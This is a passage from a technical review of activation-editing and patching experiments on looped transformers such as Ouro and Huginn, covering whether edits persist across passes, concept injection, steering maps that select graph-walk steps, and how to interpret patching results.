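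Mu and Wang (2026) provide indirect support in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*. They gave both Ouro models facts such as who has which box and what colour each box contains, then asked which colour was in a particular person's box. Accuracy rose from 58 per cent after pass one to 94 per cent after pass three in the smaller model, and from 65 to nearly 100 per cent in the larger one.

Mu and Wang then froze the queries at the last prompt position. These vectors determine what the position retrieves from earlier tokens. Holding them at their pass-one values through the later passes removed the whole gain, while the same freeze at an unrelated position did not hurt performance. So later passes retrieve facts from the prompt again with updated queries. This would give them a way to rebuild an edited concept, though the experiment doesn't show that they do.

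### When one late edit is almost enough

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026), an independent study of the smaller Ouro, found a similar recovery after early edits, but almost no advantage from repeating the edit. Merin used word problems about adding and then subtracting objects, with two-digit answers. Merin supplied the tens digit, and the model predicted the units digit.

A nine-dimensional subspace of the state at the tens digit encoded the units digit of the answer. Merin edited the state between passes by replacing its part in this subspace with the matching part from another problem, then counted how often the model gave the other problem's units digit over 2,000 pairs of problems.

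| When Merin replaced the answer's component | Other problem's digit given |
|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 0.9% |
| After pass 2 | 33% |
| After pass 3 | 90% |
| After each of passes 1, 2 and 3 | 91% |

After the pass-two edit, the remaining two passes restored the original digit in about two thirds of pairs. This suggests, as Wang and Reid's ranks do, that Ouro can rebuild what an early edit removes. But repeating the edit did only one percentage point better than a single edit after pass three.

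The results probably differ mostly because the edits had different targets. Wang and Reid changed an intermediate concept, so the model still had to work out the new answer, and a late edit left the old answer in place. Merin replaced the encoding of the answer itself, which removed the old answer and left the model almost nothing to work out. A complete pass also followed Merin's late edit, whereas Wang and Reid made their pass-four edit in the middle layers of the last pass. The model sizes and tasks differ too, so only a test of both kinds of edit on the same prompts could settle this.

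For Ouro, then, changing an intermediate concept may require edits on several passes, while replacing a nearly finished answer may take only one.

### Removing a concept

Ablation tests the same recovery without supplying a competing concept. Wang and Reid removed directions from the state on prompts each model had answered correctly, then counted how many answers remained correct. They removed either a single direction, for the concept the question depends on, or a set of ten directions. The table compares an early edit (Ouro's pass two or Huginn's second-to-last window) with a late one (Ouro's pass four or Huginn's last window).

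| Directions removed | When | Ouro answers kept, of 42 | Huginn answers kept, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, for the concept | Early only | 42 | 28 |
| One, for the concept | Late only | 32 | 17 |
| One, for the concept | All edited passes | 30 | 17 |
| Ten, chosen from the state | Early only | 6 | 27 |
| Ten, chosen from the state | Late only | 0 | 0 |
| Ten, for random words | All edited passes | 37 | 26 |

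Removing one direction on Ouro's pass two changed none of the answers. Later passes could apparently restore "Italy", or the model had enough related information to answer without it. The pass-two swaps worked better because they also supplied a wrong concept, which sometimes persisted.

Removing ten directions on pass two left only 14 per cent of the answers. For each layer and token, Wang and Reid chose the ten word directions that best reconstructed the state in an unedited run. They conclude that later passes can restore a single missing concept but not such a large part of the nameable content.

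Some of this damage may be due to how much of the state was removed. Directions chosen to reconstruct the state contain far more of it than the directions of ten random words. In Ouro, fifty such directions account for 21.5 per cent of the state's variance. A stricter control would remove unrelated directions that contain an equal share of the state.

In Ouro, repeating an ablation on every remaining pass added little or nothing to ablating on pass four alone. When Wang and Reid removed one direction, 32 answers survived the edit on pass four alone, and 30 survived the edit on all three passes. When they removed ten directions, the edit on pass four alone destroyed every answer. Timing clearly matters, since the early edit was weaker in both cases. Wang and Reid write that ablations, like swaps, must span every remaining pass, but their counts don't support that for ablations.

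This makes sense if a late ablation only has to prevent the correct answer. A late swap must also produce a different answer, which takes more computation.

Ablating the answer's direction did more damage than ablating the concept. It left intact only 8 of Ouro's 42 answers and none of Huginn's 28. This fits Merin's experiment, where edits to the answer also had strong effects when they came late.

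### Why do earlier edits fail in Huginn?

In Huginn, editing the last three windows flipped 25 of 192 answers (13 per cent). Editing the last window alone also flipped 25, with the same count in every category, while editing the second-to-last window alone flipped five (3 per cent). The calculation for repeated clamps predicts this kind of result for a single component, because each clamp replaces whatever the previous one left.

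Huginn's weakness at the task explains some of the gap between its success rate and Ouro's, but probably not all of it. Without any edit, Huginn answered only 28 of the 64 prompts correctly, compared with 42 for Ouro. If there were three swaps per prompt, as the totals imply, 84 of Huginn's trials and 126 of Ouro's used a prompt that the model could answer. Even if all the successes came from those trials, the rates would be 30 per cent for Huginn and 58 per cent for Ouro.

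The prompts don't explain the difference between Huginn's windows, since both tests used the same ones. Wang and Reid offer two explanations. In their discussion of the swaps, they argue that a word's direction is valid only near the target they fitted it for. In their discussion of the input path, they say that edits to the state decay unless something refreshes them.

Comparing the edited and unedited states on each prompt, after each remaining pass, could distinguish these explanations. If the direction stops being valid, the edit may still have a large effect four passes later, but the effect would point in different directions on different prompts. If the edit washes out, the edited state should return to the unedited one on every prompt. The averaged Jacobian can't distinguish the two explanations because its long-range values would be small in both cases.

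The existing evidence mostly favours the explanation that later passes wash out an edit. Removing ten directions in the second-to-last window left 27 of 28 answers intact, while the same operation in the last window left none. Huginn's maps are nearly the same from pass to pass, so the directions probably held similar content in both windows. Later passes more likely restored the deleted content from the re-supplied prompt. The other explanation, that a direction loses its meaning at long range, doesn't easily account for why deleting so much content did so little harm. The two windows aren't perfectly comparable, though, because the last window's target lies beyond the coda.

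General contraction may not fully explain the recovery. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) added random noise to the state partway through the loop, at 10 per cent of the state's length. The noise shrank in Huginn, with a reported ratio of 0.892, but not in the other four configurations tested. Even if noise shrank by that factor on every pass, 63 per cent would remain after four passes. A meaningful edit may disappear faster than random noise because the original prompt supplies a specific alternative to it on every pass.

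The difference between the two looped models is larger when measured in layers. The pass-two edit in Ouro flipped 21 per cent of the answers even though 103 layer runs remained after it. The edit in Huginn's second-to-last window flipped only 3 per cent, with 18 layer runs remaining after the window ended. The lower baseline can't explain a difference that large.

### Can a model name an injected concept?

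Edits that replaced a word the model was about to output succeeded more often in Huginn than in Ouro or Qwen. Wang and Reid swapped the word's direction for another word's and checked whether the new word appeared among the five most likely outputs. It did in 98 per cent of trials in Huginn (124 of 126), 80 per cent in Ouro and 69 per cent in Qwen.

The result reversed when the injected concept was one the model had not been computing and the model was asked what it was thinking of. In Ouro, the injected concept became the most likely answer in 31 per cent of trials at the highest strength. In Huginn, none of 97 concepts reached the top 100 at any strength. Qwen also failed, with its best concept reaching only rank 173.

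At the highest strength, the injections improved Huginn's median rank from about 40,700 to 16,300. The rank of "lightning" improved from 15,969 to 3,755 at the lowest strength, but only to 3,151 when the injection was sixteen times as strong. In Ouro, the rank of the same concept improved steadily from 7,524 to 8.

Wang and Reid attribute Ouro's success to the training loss on every pass. They think training Huginn with varying numbers of passes was enough for it to express concepts it had already computed, but not concepts added from outside.

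However, the two tests also differ in what they changed and where. The word swap replaced an existing concept at every token position, including the one that produced the answer. The injection added a new concept only at the user's instruction, so attention had to carry it to the answer position. In Huginn, the re-supplied prompt could have restored the original state at the instruction before enough of the injected concept reached the answer position. Injecting a new concept at the answer position, or swapping an existing one only within the instruction, would test this explanation.

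*Loop as a Bridge* (2026), another study of Ouro, suggests that the timing of an injection also matters. Ouro became better at identifying an injected concept only when the injection came in the final pass. Earlier injections did not become easier to recognise as more passes followed. Wang and Reid generally edited Ouro on passes two to four, so the edit on pass four may have produced most of their 31 per cent, but they didn't report results for each pass in this test.

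An injected concept can steer a model even when the model can't name it, so Huginn's failure to name injected concepts isn't evidence that its state was unaffected. Ouro's success at naming them also doesn't show that an early injection persists through the loop.

### Changing the input instead of the state

Experimenters can also intervene on Huginn's encoded prompt $e$. In the input swaps described earlier, Wang and Reid replaced $e$ from a chosen pass onwards, and the answer followed the new prompt in all 30 configurations, even when only four of the sixteen passes remained.

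The old answer lost its high rank within about two passes of the change, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four. Swapping the state at a similar point, in the second-to-last window, had flipped only 3 per cent of answers. The input edits could change more than one direction, and the prompts were different, but only the input edit kept acting on later passes.

Huginn's design makes this exact. If $A$ and $B$ are the two halves of the learned matrix that combines the state with the encoded prompt, each pass begins by computing

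$$Ah_t + Be.$$

If the experimenter replaces $e$ with $e'$, the result becomes

$$Ah_t + Be' = (Ah_t + Be) + B(e' - e).$$

Replacing the input from some pass onwards is therefore the same as adding the fixed vector $B(e'-e)$ where the input enters each remaining pass. Each token has its own vector, which has a natural size because both encodings come from real prompts.

The input swap's second advantage over a state edit is that it removes the source from which later passes would rebuild the original answer. If an experimenter changes "Italy" in the state but leaves the prompt encoding alone, every later pass still receives the description that leads to Italy, whereas after an input swap it receives one that leads to the new answer.

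Weakening the input also acts as a sustained edit. Wang and Reid multiplied $e$ by a factor $\alpha$ from some pass onwards, which amounts to subtracting $(1-\alpha)Be$ on every remaining pass. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the model still gave the original next word for seven or eight of the eight prompts. At 0.25 or less, it gave a different word for every prompt, even when the input was weakened on only the last four passes.

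When Wang and Reid removed the input completely halfway through Huginn's run, the median rank of the correct answer worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one pass, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. They conclude that Huginn's state retains information for only about two passes and that the model keeps recomputing the state's content from the input.

The input swaps support this account better than the removal does. The model was never trained without $e$, so removing it may push the state somewhere useless and erase old content that the state would otherwise have retained. A swapped input is at least the kind of input the model was trained on, but a new prompt may overwrite old content at a different speed than the content would fade by itself.

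The averaged Jacobians support the same conclusion. On a scale that adjusts for the width of the state, the average influence of a mid-loop state fell below 0.06 within four or five passes. The influence of the second prelude layer stayed between 0.54 and 0.77 for every target, because the model keeps receiving that layer's output, the encoding.

A further experiment could separate the effect of changing the input from the effect of repeating the change. The experimenter would supply the new encoding for one pass, restore the old one, and track both answers through the remaining passes. The other results suggest that Huginn would return to its original answer after an early one-pass change, though a change on the last pass might still affect the output.

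Ouro has no repeated input to replace. The closest equivalent is to edit the prompt's representation before the first pass, or to edit all the relevant prompt content in a later state. A single edit of this kind can last because the model has no other copy of the prompt. Changing the words that lead to Italy should therefore last longer in Ouro than changing "Italy" itself, even if both edits occur on just one pass. Wang and Reid didn't test this prediction.

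### How far do these results generalise?

Wang and Reid repeated their tests on the Thinking version of the larger Ouro, which had been trained further on written reasoning. Swaps on passes two, three and four together flipped 35 per cent of its answers, compared with 17, 28 and 26 per cent for each pass alone. Removing one direction on pass two again left almost all answers intact (97 per cent), while removing ten left 11 per cent intact. The rate for injected concepts was again 31 per cent.

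The Ouro findings therefore hold after substantial further training, but this is not an independent replication because both versions come from the same original model. Merin's results from the smaller Ouro add evidence for recovery. However, the developers built the larger model from the smaller one, so the two share part of their training. Huginn has no comparable repeat.

*Same Head, Different Calls?*, an anonymous study of the larger Ouro that Mu and Wang cite, found that the effect of replacing an attention head's output can disappear one pass later. This fits with the idea that later passes undo narrow edits, although the study used a different kind of edit.

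The comparison between Ouro and Huginn can't show which design choice causes their different behaviour. Wang and Reid tested one pretrained model of each kind, and the two differ in input path, training loss, layers per pass and training data.

The most informative follow-up would be to train four small models on the same data, one for each combination of two factors: whether the prompt is repeated, and whether the training loss is applied after every pass or only at the end. If repeating the prompt undoes early edits, recovery should be stronger in both models that receive the repeated prompt. If training on every pass lets a model name injected concepts, both models trained that way should name them, with or without the repeated prompt.

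## Can an edit choose what the next pass computes, and does that control survive repetition?

In small models, an edit to the state can almost always determine which of two operations the same frozen layers carry out on the next pass. Repeated edits are much less reliable. In the best-studied model, two edits in a row usually work, but accuracy drops below 60 per cent by the third and to chance by the fifth. Training the edit for repeated use extends its range, but not far beyond the number of passes covered in training.

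The edits in this section change the operation and leave the question unchanged. This differs from the concept swaps in Ouro, where Wang and Reid replaced Italy with Japan but kept the same operation, finding a capital.

### Following links in a graph

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang trained small carry loops to follow links in a graph. Each graph has ten nodes, and every node has exactly one successor. The prompt lists the ten links, then gives a starting node and a number of hops (links to follow). The model has to output the final node. Because the links are random, a successor can't be predicted from a node's label and has to be looked up in the prompt.

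Take the graph

$$0 \to 4 \to 7 \to 2 \to 9 \to 5 \to 1 \to 8 \to 3 \to 6 \to 0.$$

Eight hops from node 0 lead through 4, 7, 2, 9, 5, 1 and 8 to node 3.

The main model applies a two-layer block six times, and its training loss covered only the answer after the sixth pass. Eight hops don't divide evenly into six passes, so the model had to learn how many hops to cover on each pass. When Wu and colleagues applied the output head after every pass, the most common prediction advanced by two hops on the second and third passes and by one hop on each of the last three. Among twelve similar models with eight passes, five advanced one hop per pass, two advanced two hops per pass, and the rest were irregular. Sharing weights across passes evidently doesn't fix how many hops along the walk each pass covers.

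Training strongly influences this pace. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped models to compute a running result at every position of a sequence. In 23 models, the number of positions solved per pass closely matched the sequence length divided by the number of passes allowed in training. Retraining with a tighter limit on passes doubled the speed of a model that had solved one position per pass. An edit would have to change the pace without retraining.

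### One edit, one chosen step

Wu and colleagues froze the model and trained a map $J$ that changes the state just before a pass:

$$h_{t+1} = F(J(h_t)).$$

This $J$ is a steering map, not a Jacobian. It has the form

$$J(h) = h(D + AB) + b,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix, $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices whose product has rank 48 at most, and $b$ is a fixed vector. If $D$ is the identity and $AB$ is zero, the map simply adds $b$, as in ordinary steering. The matrices allow the change to depend on the state as well.

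Edits of this form were used earlier in ordinary language models. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved that adding a fixed vector is the best such edit, in the least-squares sense, if the goal is only to give one group of activations the same average as another. Choosing the right successor on every graph is harder than matching an average.

The map acts on each token separately, so it can't retrieve a link from elsewhere in the prompt. In the example, the state after six passes should encode node 3, but the link from 3 to 6 is in other tokens, and only the attention layers in the frozen block can retrieve it. In a test with two edits in a row, the answer read after the second edit but before the block ran was correct in only 0.7 per cent of cases.

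The experiment used two trained maps, one to make the next pass advance by one hop and the other to make it advance by two. If node 3 leads to 6 and 6 leads to 0, the first map should produce 6 from node 3 and the second should produce 0. The test graphs were not used to train either the model or the maps. Without an edit, an extra pass advanced by one hop in 48.2 per cent of cases. The one-hop map raised this to 99.6 per cent, and the two-hop map produced a two-hop advance in 98.2 per cent of cases.

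The one-hop map therefore mostly made the model do reliably what it already did about half the time. The two-hop map is stronger evidence for control because it produced a different answer from the same state, with the same weights and number of passes.

A fixed vector can similarly control which step a re-read loop computes next. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained a model to start from one entity and apply a list of relations, one per pass. The state of each relation's token changes after the relation is applied. When they replaced the state of the next relation's token with that token's state from a later pass, the model skipped that relation and applied the following one in all 58 test cases.

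They then averaged the difference between the "due" and "used" states over many examples. With the used state in place, the model applied the scheduled relation correctly in 9.4 per cent of cases. Adding the average difference raised this to 100 per cent, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 9.4 per cent. The average difference also worked at positions beyond the training length, where it restored roughly the model's normal accuracy.

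### Repeating the edit

To test repetition, Wu and colleagues alternated between applying a map and running the block. In the example graph, two one-hop edits should lead from 3 to 6 and then to 0. A one-hop edit and a two-hop edit should lead from 3 to 4 in either order.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the main model reached the right node. The mixed sequences are random orders of one-hop and two-hop edits.

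| Edits so far | One-hop every pass | Two-hop every pass | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| 2 | 93.6 | 68.1 | 78.9 |
| 3 | 57.9 | 23.4 | 39.7 |
| 4 | 20.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 9.3 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.6 | 10.1 |

A second set of 512 graphs gave nearly the same results. At the third pass, accuracy was 56.3 per cent for repeated one-hop edits and 23.6 per cent for repeated two-hop edits. At the eighth pass, accuracy for mixed sequences was 10.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a random guess among ten nodes.

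Leaving the second edit out of the one-hop sequence cut accuracy from 93.6 to 48.3 per cent. The order of the edits also mattered, with one hop and then two reaching the right node in 65.3 per cent of cases, compared with 74.5 per cent for two hops and then one. How well an edit works therefore depends on the state that the previous edit left.

By the eighth pass, the mixed edits did worse than no edits. The unedited model scored 16.2 per cent, and always repeating the original answer would have scored 17.1 per cent. Both figures exceed 10 per cent because some walks return to the original answer's node.

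In three of the other four models tested, two consecutive one-hop edits succeeded in only 18 to 23 per cent of cases, while two consecutive two-hop edits succeeded in 85 to 98 per cent. Without edits, these three models mostly moved two hops per pass. An edit may be easier to repeat when it produces a step that the model already tends to take, though five models are too few to establish this.

### What builds up when edits repeat?

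Repeated edits can compound in three ways. Displacement grows if the state moves farther and farther from where it would have been without edits. Useful steps add up if each edit advances the walk as intended. Error accumulates if the state moves farther and farther from where the edits should have put it.

The number of useful steps, the total displacement and the accumulated error don't always grow together. On the example graph, ten perfect one-hop edits would lead from node 3 back to node 3, so ten useful steps would leave the answer unchanged. In the linear model, repeatedly adding a constant can produce a large displacement with no error. The table above gives the number of useful steps, which probably stop because error accumulates.

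Wu and colleagues trained each map only on states that the model had reached without edits after six passes. The second edit acts on $F(J(h_6))$, a state that was not in the map's training data. If that state differs slightly from the training states, the map and the block may handle it slightly worse, and the third edit would then start from a state even further from the training data.

Small errors add up as repeated additions do in the linear model, except that both the steering map and the block now rescale the existing error on each pass. If the map stretches an error by a factor of 1.5 and the block then shrinks it to 0.8 of that size, each edited pass enlarges the error by a factor of 1.2. So a loop that removes disturbances without edits can amplify them when an edit acts on every pass.

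A closely related problem occurs in robotics, where a controller trained to copy an expert makes small errors that carry it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover, and there it makes larger ones. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the total error of a smooth, deterministic controller can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the system it controls damps every disturbance. A learned controller can therefore make a stable system unstable. The theorem doesn't show that steering maps must fail, because its proof relies on the learner not knowing how the system responds, whereas Wu and colleagues trained their maps through the actual block.

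The steered walks also fail faster than a constant error rate would predict. If $p_k$ is the chance of a first mistake at step $k$, the chance of getting all $K$ steps right is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-p_k),$$

as Liang and colleagues write for their own walks. If every one-hop edit failed as rarely as the first, at 0.4 per cent, about 97 per cent of eight-edit runs would succeed. Suppose that a run can only be right at one step if it was right at the step before. The table then implies failure rates of about 6 per cent on the second edit, 38 per cent on the third and 65 per cent on the fourth.

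Much of this damage seems to stay hidden until the next pass. After two one-hop edits the answer was still nearly always right, yet the third edit often failed. Liang and colleagues found a similar gap in a carry loop without steering maps. They compared the state that encoded an entity partway through a walk with the state at the same position five passes later. The later state still contained the entity, but in a form that the next pass couldn't use. The output head still identified the entity in 96.9 per cent of cases, but the model's score for the next step from it fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a single vector raised the score to 0.698.

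*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) showed the same problem with questions such as "Who is the wife of Alice's son?". The paper's two-pass model had to find the son on the first pass and his wife on the second. For people who had appeared in its training only in single facts, the model identified the son with near certainty after the first pass but answered just 8.3 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers then moved the state at one position halfway towards the embedding of the person that state represented, the form in which names enter the first pass. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

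The state can also drift in ways that the output head doesn't register, such as the growth in length that Sharma and Vu found. No one has yet checked which kind of drift disrupts the steered graph walks. One could test this by pulling the state back towards its normal form after each edited pass, as Fu and colleagues did, and checking whether the third and fourth edits work better.

Looped models don't reliably repair such errors. Liang and colleagues examined unedited runs beyond the training length that produced a wrong intermediate answer. After the first wrong answer, none of the 21 runs with 19 relations recovered and stayed correct for the rest of the walk, and neither did any of the 64 runs with 29 relations.

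A model that corrected errors in its own state would be harder to steer. Zhang and colleagues copied part of the state from a run on one input into a run on another. One model returned to the answers for its original input at 99 per cent of the affected positions, while another kept at least 97 per cent of the transplanted content. The first model would probably remove small errors between edits, but it might remove the edits too.

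### Training the edit for repeated use

An obvious remedy is to train the map on the states that its own earlier edits produce. Wu and colleagues did this with twelve models that walked eight-node graphs. They applied a single map before every pass and trained it over the first 16 passes. On new graphs that each formed a single eight-node cycle, accuracy was 97.4 per cent over passes 9 to 16 but 35.1 per cent over passes 17 to 32, and it fell in all twelve models. Without the map, the models scored 12.5 per cent in both ranges, which is what a model would score by staying on one node.

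A second experiment tested the model on following relations among 64 entities and showed a similar limit. The model had learned to apply up to three relations, one per pass, and the map's training covered sequences of 4 to 16 relations. Within that range, the map raised accuracy from 2.5 to 99.9 per cent. Accuracy was still 99.6 per cent at 17 relations, but it fell to 85.7 per cent at 19 and averaged 1.7 per cent between 25 and 32, no better than guessing.

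With the map, a block trained for three passes worked almost perfectly for 17, so extra passes alone are unlikely to make steering fail.

Unedited loops also have limits. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a finite "extrapolation window" in which extra passes help. Some of Zhang and colleagues' models became less accurate when they ran well past the end of their computation. A steering map can apparently move such a limit considerably, but none of these experiments removed it.

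The parity experiments show how a small timing error can build up. The task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, using one pass per bit. Wu and colleagues trained three models on strings of up to 20 bits, and a map for each model on strings of 20 to 40 bits. On strings of 101 to 500 bits, the maps raised accuracy from 45.1 to 73.7 per cent in one model, from 35.3 to 55.7 in another, and only from 44.0 to 45.2 in the last. The researchers also tested the model with the largest gain on strings of 505 to 1,000 bits, where the map lowered accuracy from 47.6 to 36.4 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

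Part of the problem was that the right answer appeared on the wrong pass. Without the map, the best pass for reading the answer in that model drifted by about one pass for every 100 bits, which is negligible at 20 bits. The map cut the drift to about a fifth of that. Timing can't be the full explanation, though, because in the model with almost no gain, the map made the drift worse and accuracy still rose slightly.

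Steering within the training range also works in a much larger model. Wu and colleagues turned the ordinary language model Qwen3-8B into a loop by repeating all 36 of its layers as a block, and adapted it to tasks such as doubling a number up to four times. They then trained one map on requests for up to eight steps. On requests for five to eight steps, every run began with the same four steered passes. Four more steered passes gave 89.7 per cent correct answers, while continuing with only the block gave 28.6 per cent and applying only the map gave 31.3 per cent. The higher accuracy therefore required both the map's edit and the block's computation after it.

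### How the edit reaches the answer

An attention head's output is $\alpha V$, where the attention pattern $\alpha$ sets the weight on each token and $V$ holds the tokens' values. Wu and colleagues patched the pattern from one run into another but kept the receiving run's values, so the patch changed only the weights on those values.

Suppose the first run is at node C, and its graph contains the link C → D. The receiving run is at A, and its graph contains A → B and C → E. If the researchers patch in only the head's attention pattern from the first run, the head should attend to the receiving run's link from C and retrieve E. If they patch in the head's whole output instead, the receiving run should get D.

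That is mostly what happened. Patching the pattern of one selected head produced E in 77.8 per cent of cases, and patching its output produced D in 80.9 per cent. These are averages over three models, which the researchers chose because the models' own walks mixed one-hop and two-hop steps.

The next tests used the same three models but gave both runs the same prompt. The runs differed only in which steering map they used, if any.

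| Receiving run | Pattern taken from | Answer counted | Before patch | After patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | One-hop run | One hop | 39.2% | 61.6% |
| One-hop map | Unsteered run | One hop | 99.7% | 68.1% |
| One-hop map | Two-hop run | Two hops | 0.1% | 65.9% |
| Two-hop map | One-hop run | One hop | 0.5% | 78.5% |

In the last two rows, changing only the second layer's attention pattern usually switched the answer to the other map's target. But the patches didn't reproduce the full effect of steering, so the map must also act through something else, such as the values or the first layer. The patches in the first two rows changed the pattern only at the answer position, while those in the last two changed it at every token.

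The result was cleaner in the larger Ouro. Wu and colleagues wrote the graph as sentences like "Alice passes the letter to Bob", with ten people in a circle, and asked who had the letter after a given number of steps. They fine-tuned Ouro on one to four steps, then froze its weights and trained a map on one to eight steps. The map acts before the model's second, third and fourth passes.

On 256 eight-step questions, Ouro answered none correctly without the map and 251 with it. It answered 248 correctly without the map when the attention patterns of sixteen heads on the fourth pass were patched in from the steered run. It answered none correctly when the patch used the steered values instead, or patterns from a different graph, from the second pass, or from sixteen other heads in the same layers.

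This shows how the effect of steering reaches Ouro's answer, but not how the model completed the eight steps. By the fourth pass of the steered run, the map had already acted three times, and the patterns could point almost directly to the right name. Patching them may transfer the result of the walk without the ability to do it. Patching patterns from earlier passes into the same passes of the unsteered run could show where the extra steps occur.

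### Training decides which steps an edit can select

A steering map might select an operation that the block has already learned, or it might supply a new one. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-pass models on eight-hop walks. The models in each pair shared the same initial weights and training data. One received a loss only on the final answer, while the other also received a loss after each earlier pass, training it to advance exactly one hop per pass.

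The researchers froze the models and trained separate maps, applied after the eighth pass, to make one extra pass stay at the answer, advance one hop, or advance two hops.

| Training loss | Extra pass without a map | Stay, with map | One hop, with map | Two hops, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the last pass only | stays | 100% | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| After every pass | one hop | 100% | 100% | 13.2% |

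Models trained to take single hops could be steered perfectly to take one hop but poorly to take two. Models free to choose their own route were steered less reliably to take one hop but more accurately to take two, and this two-hop advantage appeared in all five pairs. If the map alone could supply any operation, the training loss should have mattered much less.

The results don't establish the limits of what a model has learned. All the maps were linear and of limited rank, so a more flexible edit might elicit two-hop steps that these did not. The maps also gave the step-by-step models some two-hop ability that never appeared in their extra pass without steering.

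A similar comparison in Ouro appears to show a larger effect but is harder to interpret. The task was to delete neighbouring pairs of antonyms from a list, one pair at a time, and name the pair deleted at a given step. With a map, the version trained only on final answers was right on 98.0 per cent of requests for steps five to eight, and the version trained on every pass was right on 7.8 per cent. Without a map, neither version got any right. However, the version trained on every pass had always been asked for four deletions, so it had never needed to use the number in the question. Its map may have failed for that reason rather than because of the losses on earlier passes. The graph models avoid this problem because both models in each comparison always received the same eight-hop request.

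## What can patching between passes reveal, and when does it mislead?

Patching between passes can show on which pass, and at which token, a looped model forms an answer or loses it. Ordinary transformers don't allow this test because they have no earlier run of the same layer to copy from. The main danger is misreading a null result. A patch may change nothing because both passes hold the same state, because later passes undo the edit, or because the rest of the model has already used the old value.

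### Copying from another input

The donor run supplies the activation, and the recipient run receives it. The donor can be a run on a different input, with the activation usually taken at the same pass. Liang and colleagues call this a cross-example swap. It tests whether the state at one place carries the content that determines what comes next. In the strictest version, researchers predict an answer that neither run would have given. If the donor's state encodes entity $e$ and the recipient's next relation is $r$, the patched run should produce $r(e)$.

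In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small re-read loops to simulate simple machines, which allowed them to make equally exact predictions. Each machine has four, six or eight states. When it reads a symbol, a table in the prompt determines its output and next state, and the model has to give both after each of 32 symbols. The model solves one symbol per pass, so its answer at symbol 8 first becomes correct on pass 8.

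The researchers paired inputs that had the same table and the same last 24 symbols but different beginnings. They copied the single vector at symbol 8 after pass 8 from the donor run to the recipient run. If that vector carries the machine's state, the recipient should continue exactly as the donor did. It did so at all 24 remaining symbols, in all 237 usable pairs and in each of ten models.

In 19 of the 256 pairs, both beginnings led to the same later answers, so a model that ignored the patch would have passed them. As a control, the team ran a sham patch, which copies a run's own vector back into the same place, and it changed no predictions.

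The third control is the unpatched run, read after the same passes. These models keep an answer only briefly, so Zhou and colleagues read symbol 9 after pass 9, symbol 10 after pass 10, and so on. After pass 32, only 38 per cent of the intermediate answers were still correct even in the unpatched runs, so reading every symbol then would have made the patch look like a failure.

Accuracy alone can't distinguish a transferred answer from a damaged one. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, addressed this by measuring the donor share. Their looped model, which has a separate memory cell, computes successive rows of a pattern of zeros and ones, then must return an earlier row on request. They swapped the memory cell between two inputs and scored only the digits on which the two correct answers differed. A donor share of 100 per cent means the output matches the donor's answer, 0 means it matches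 the recipient's, and 50 means it carries no information about either.

When asked for the row from two steps back, one model returned exactly the donor's row for 99.6 per cent of test inputs. For some other rows it almost never returned the donor's, so it must have stored those rows outside the cell. An experimenter who tested only one kind of request could have concluded either that the cell stores the rows or that it doesn't.

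A successful patch should also be compared with a random one, because any large disturbance might change the answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), a study of ordinary transformers, replaces each successful patch with vectors of the same length that point further and further from the original direction, ending with a random one. If the random vector works equally well, the patch's content wasn't responsible for the changed answer.

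### Copying from another pass

A temporal swap takes the donor activation from another pass over the same input to test whether the changes between the two passes matter. Skipping or repeating passes reveals less than its apparent similarity to this test suggests.

Let $h_t$ be the whole state after pass $t$ of a run with $T$ passes. If an experimenter replaces $h_t$ with an earlier state $h_s$, the remaining passes produce

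$$F^{\,T-t}(h_s) = h_{T-(t-s)}.$$

This is the state the unedited model reached $t-s$ passes before the end. In Ouro, for example, copying the whole state from after pass 1 to after pass 3 makes pass 4 repeat pass 2. Likewise, skipping $k$ passes gives $h_{T-k}$ and repeating $k$ passes gives $h_{T+k}$, wherever in the run the skip or repeat occurs.

Skipping pass 2 is the same experiment as skipping pass 15 if every token skips the pass, the encoded input stays constant and no pass has its own parameters. Such whole-state edits only test how the answer depends on the number of passes, though they are a good check on the code because the replayed run has to match the unedited one exactly. To learn about a particular part of the state, the experimenter has to replace only that part and keep the rest of the state from the later pass.

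### Where do intermediate answers form?

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) used patching to find where small carry loops work out the middle step of a two-step question. For example, to identify "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", the model first has to find John Lennon, the bridge, and then Yoko Ono. The experiment used artificial facts, and each prompt consisted of a starting entity and two relations, each a single token. The looped model ran a four-layer block twice and was compared with an ordinary eight-layer transformer.

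The researchers corrupted the starting entity and the first relation, which removed the information needed to reach the right answer. They then restored the original activation at the first relation's position, one depth at a time, and measured how much the score for the right answer recovered. They also applied the output head to the state at each depth to see at which depth the bridge became readable.

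The hardest questions combined facts that the models had learned individually but never used together in training. In the looped model, restoring the activation at any layer of the first pass helped, so information about the first step was present at the restored position during that pass. The second pass could then use the same layers to look up the second fact. In the ordinary transformer, the bridge entity, which links the two facts, became readable only from about layer 7 of 8. This left too little depth for the second lookup, and the final answer never appeared.

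Restoring an early layer may restore only the information needed to derive the bridge, such as "*Imagine*" and "performer", and not yet the bridge itself, "Lennon". The patch shows that the necessary information passed through that position, while the readout gives a better idea of when the model derived the bridge from it.

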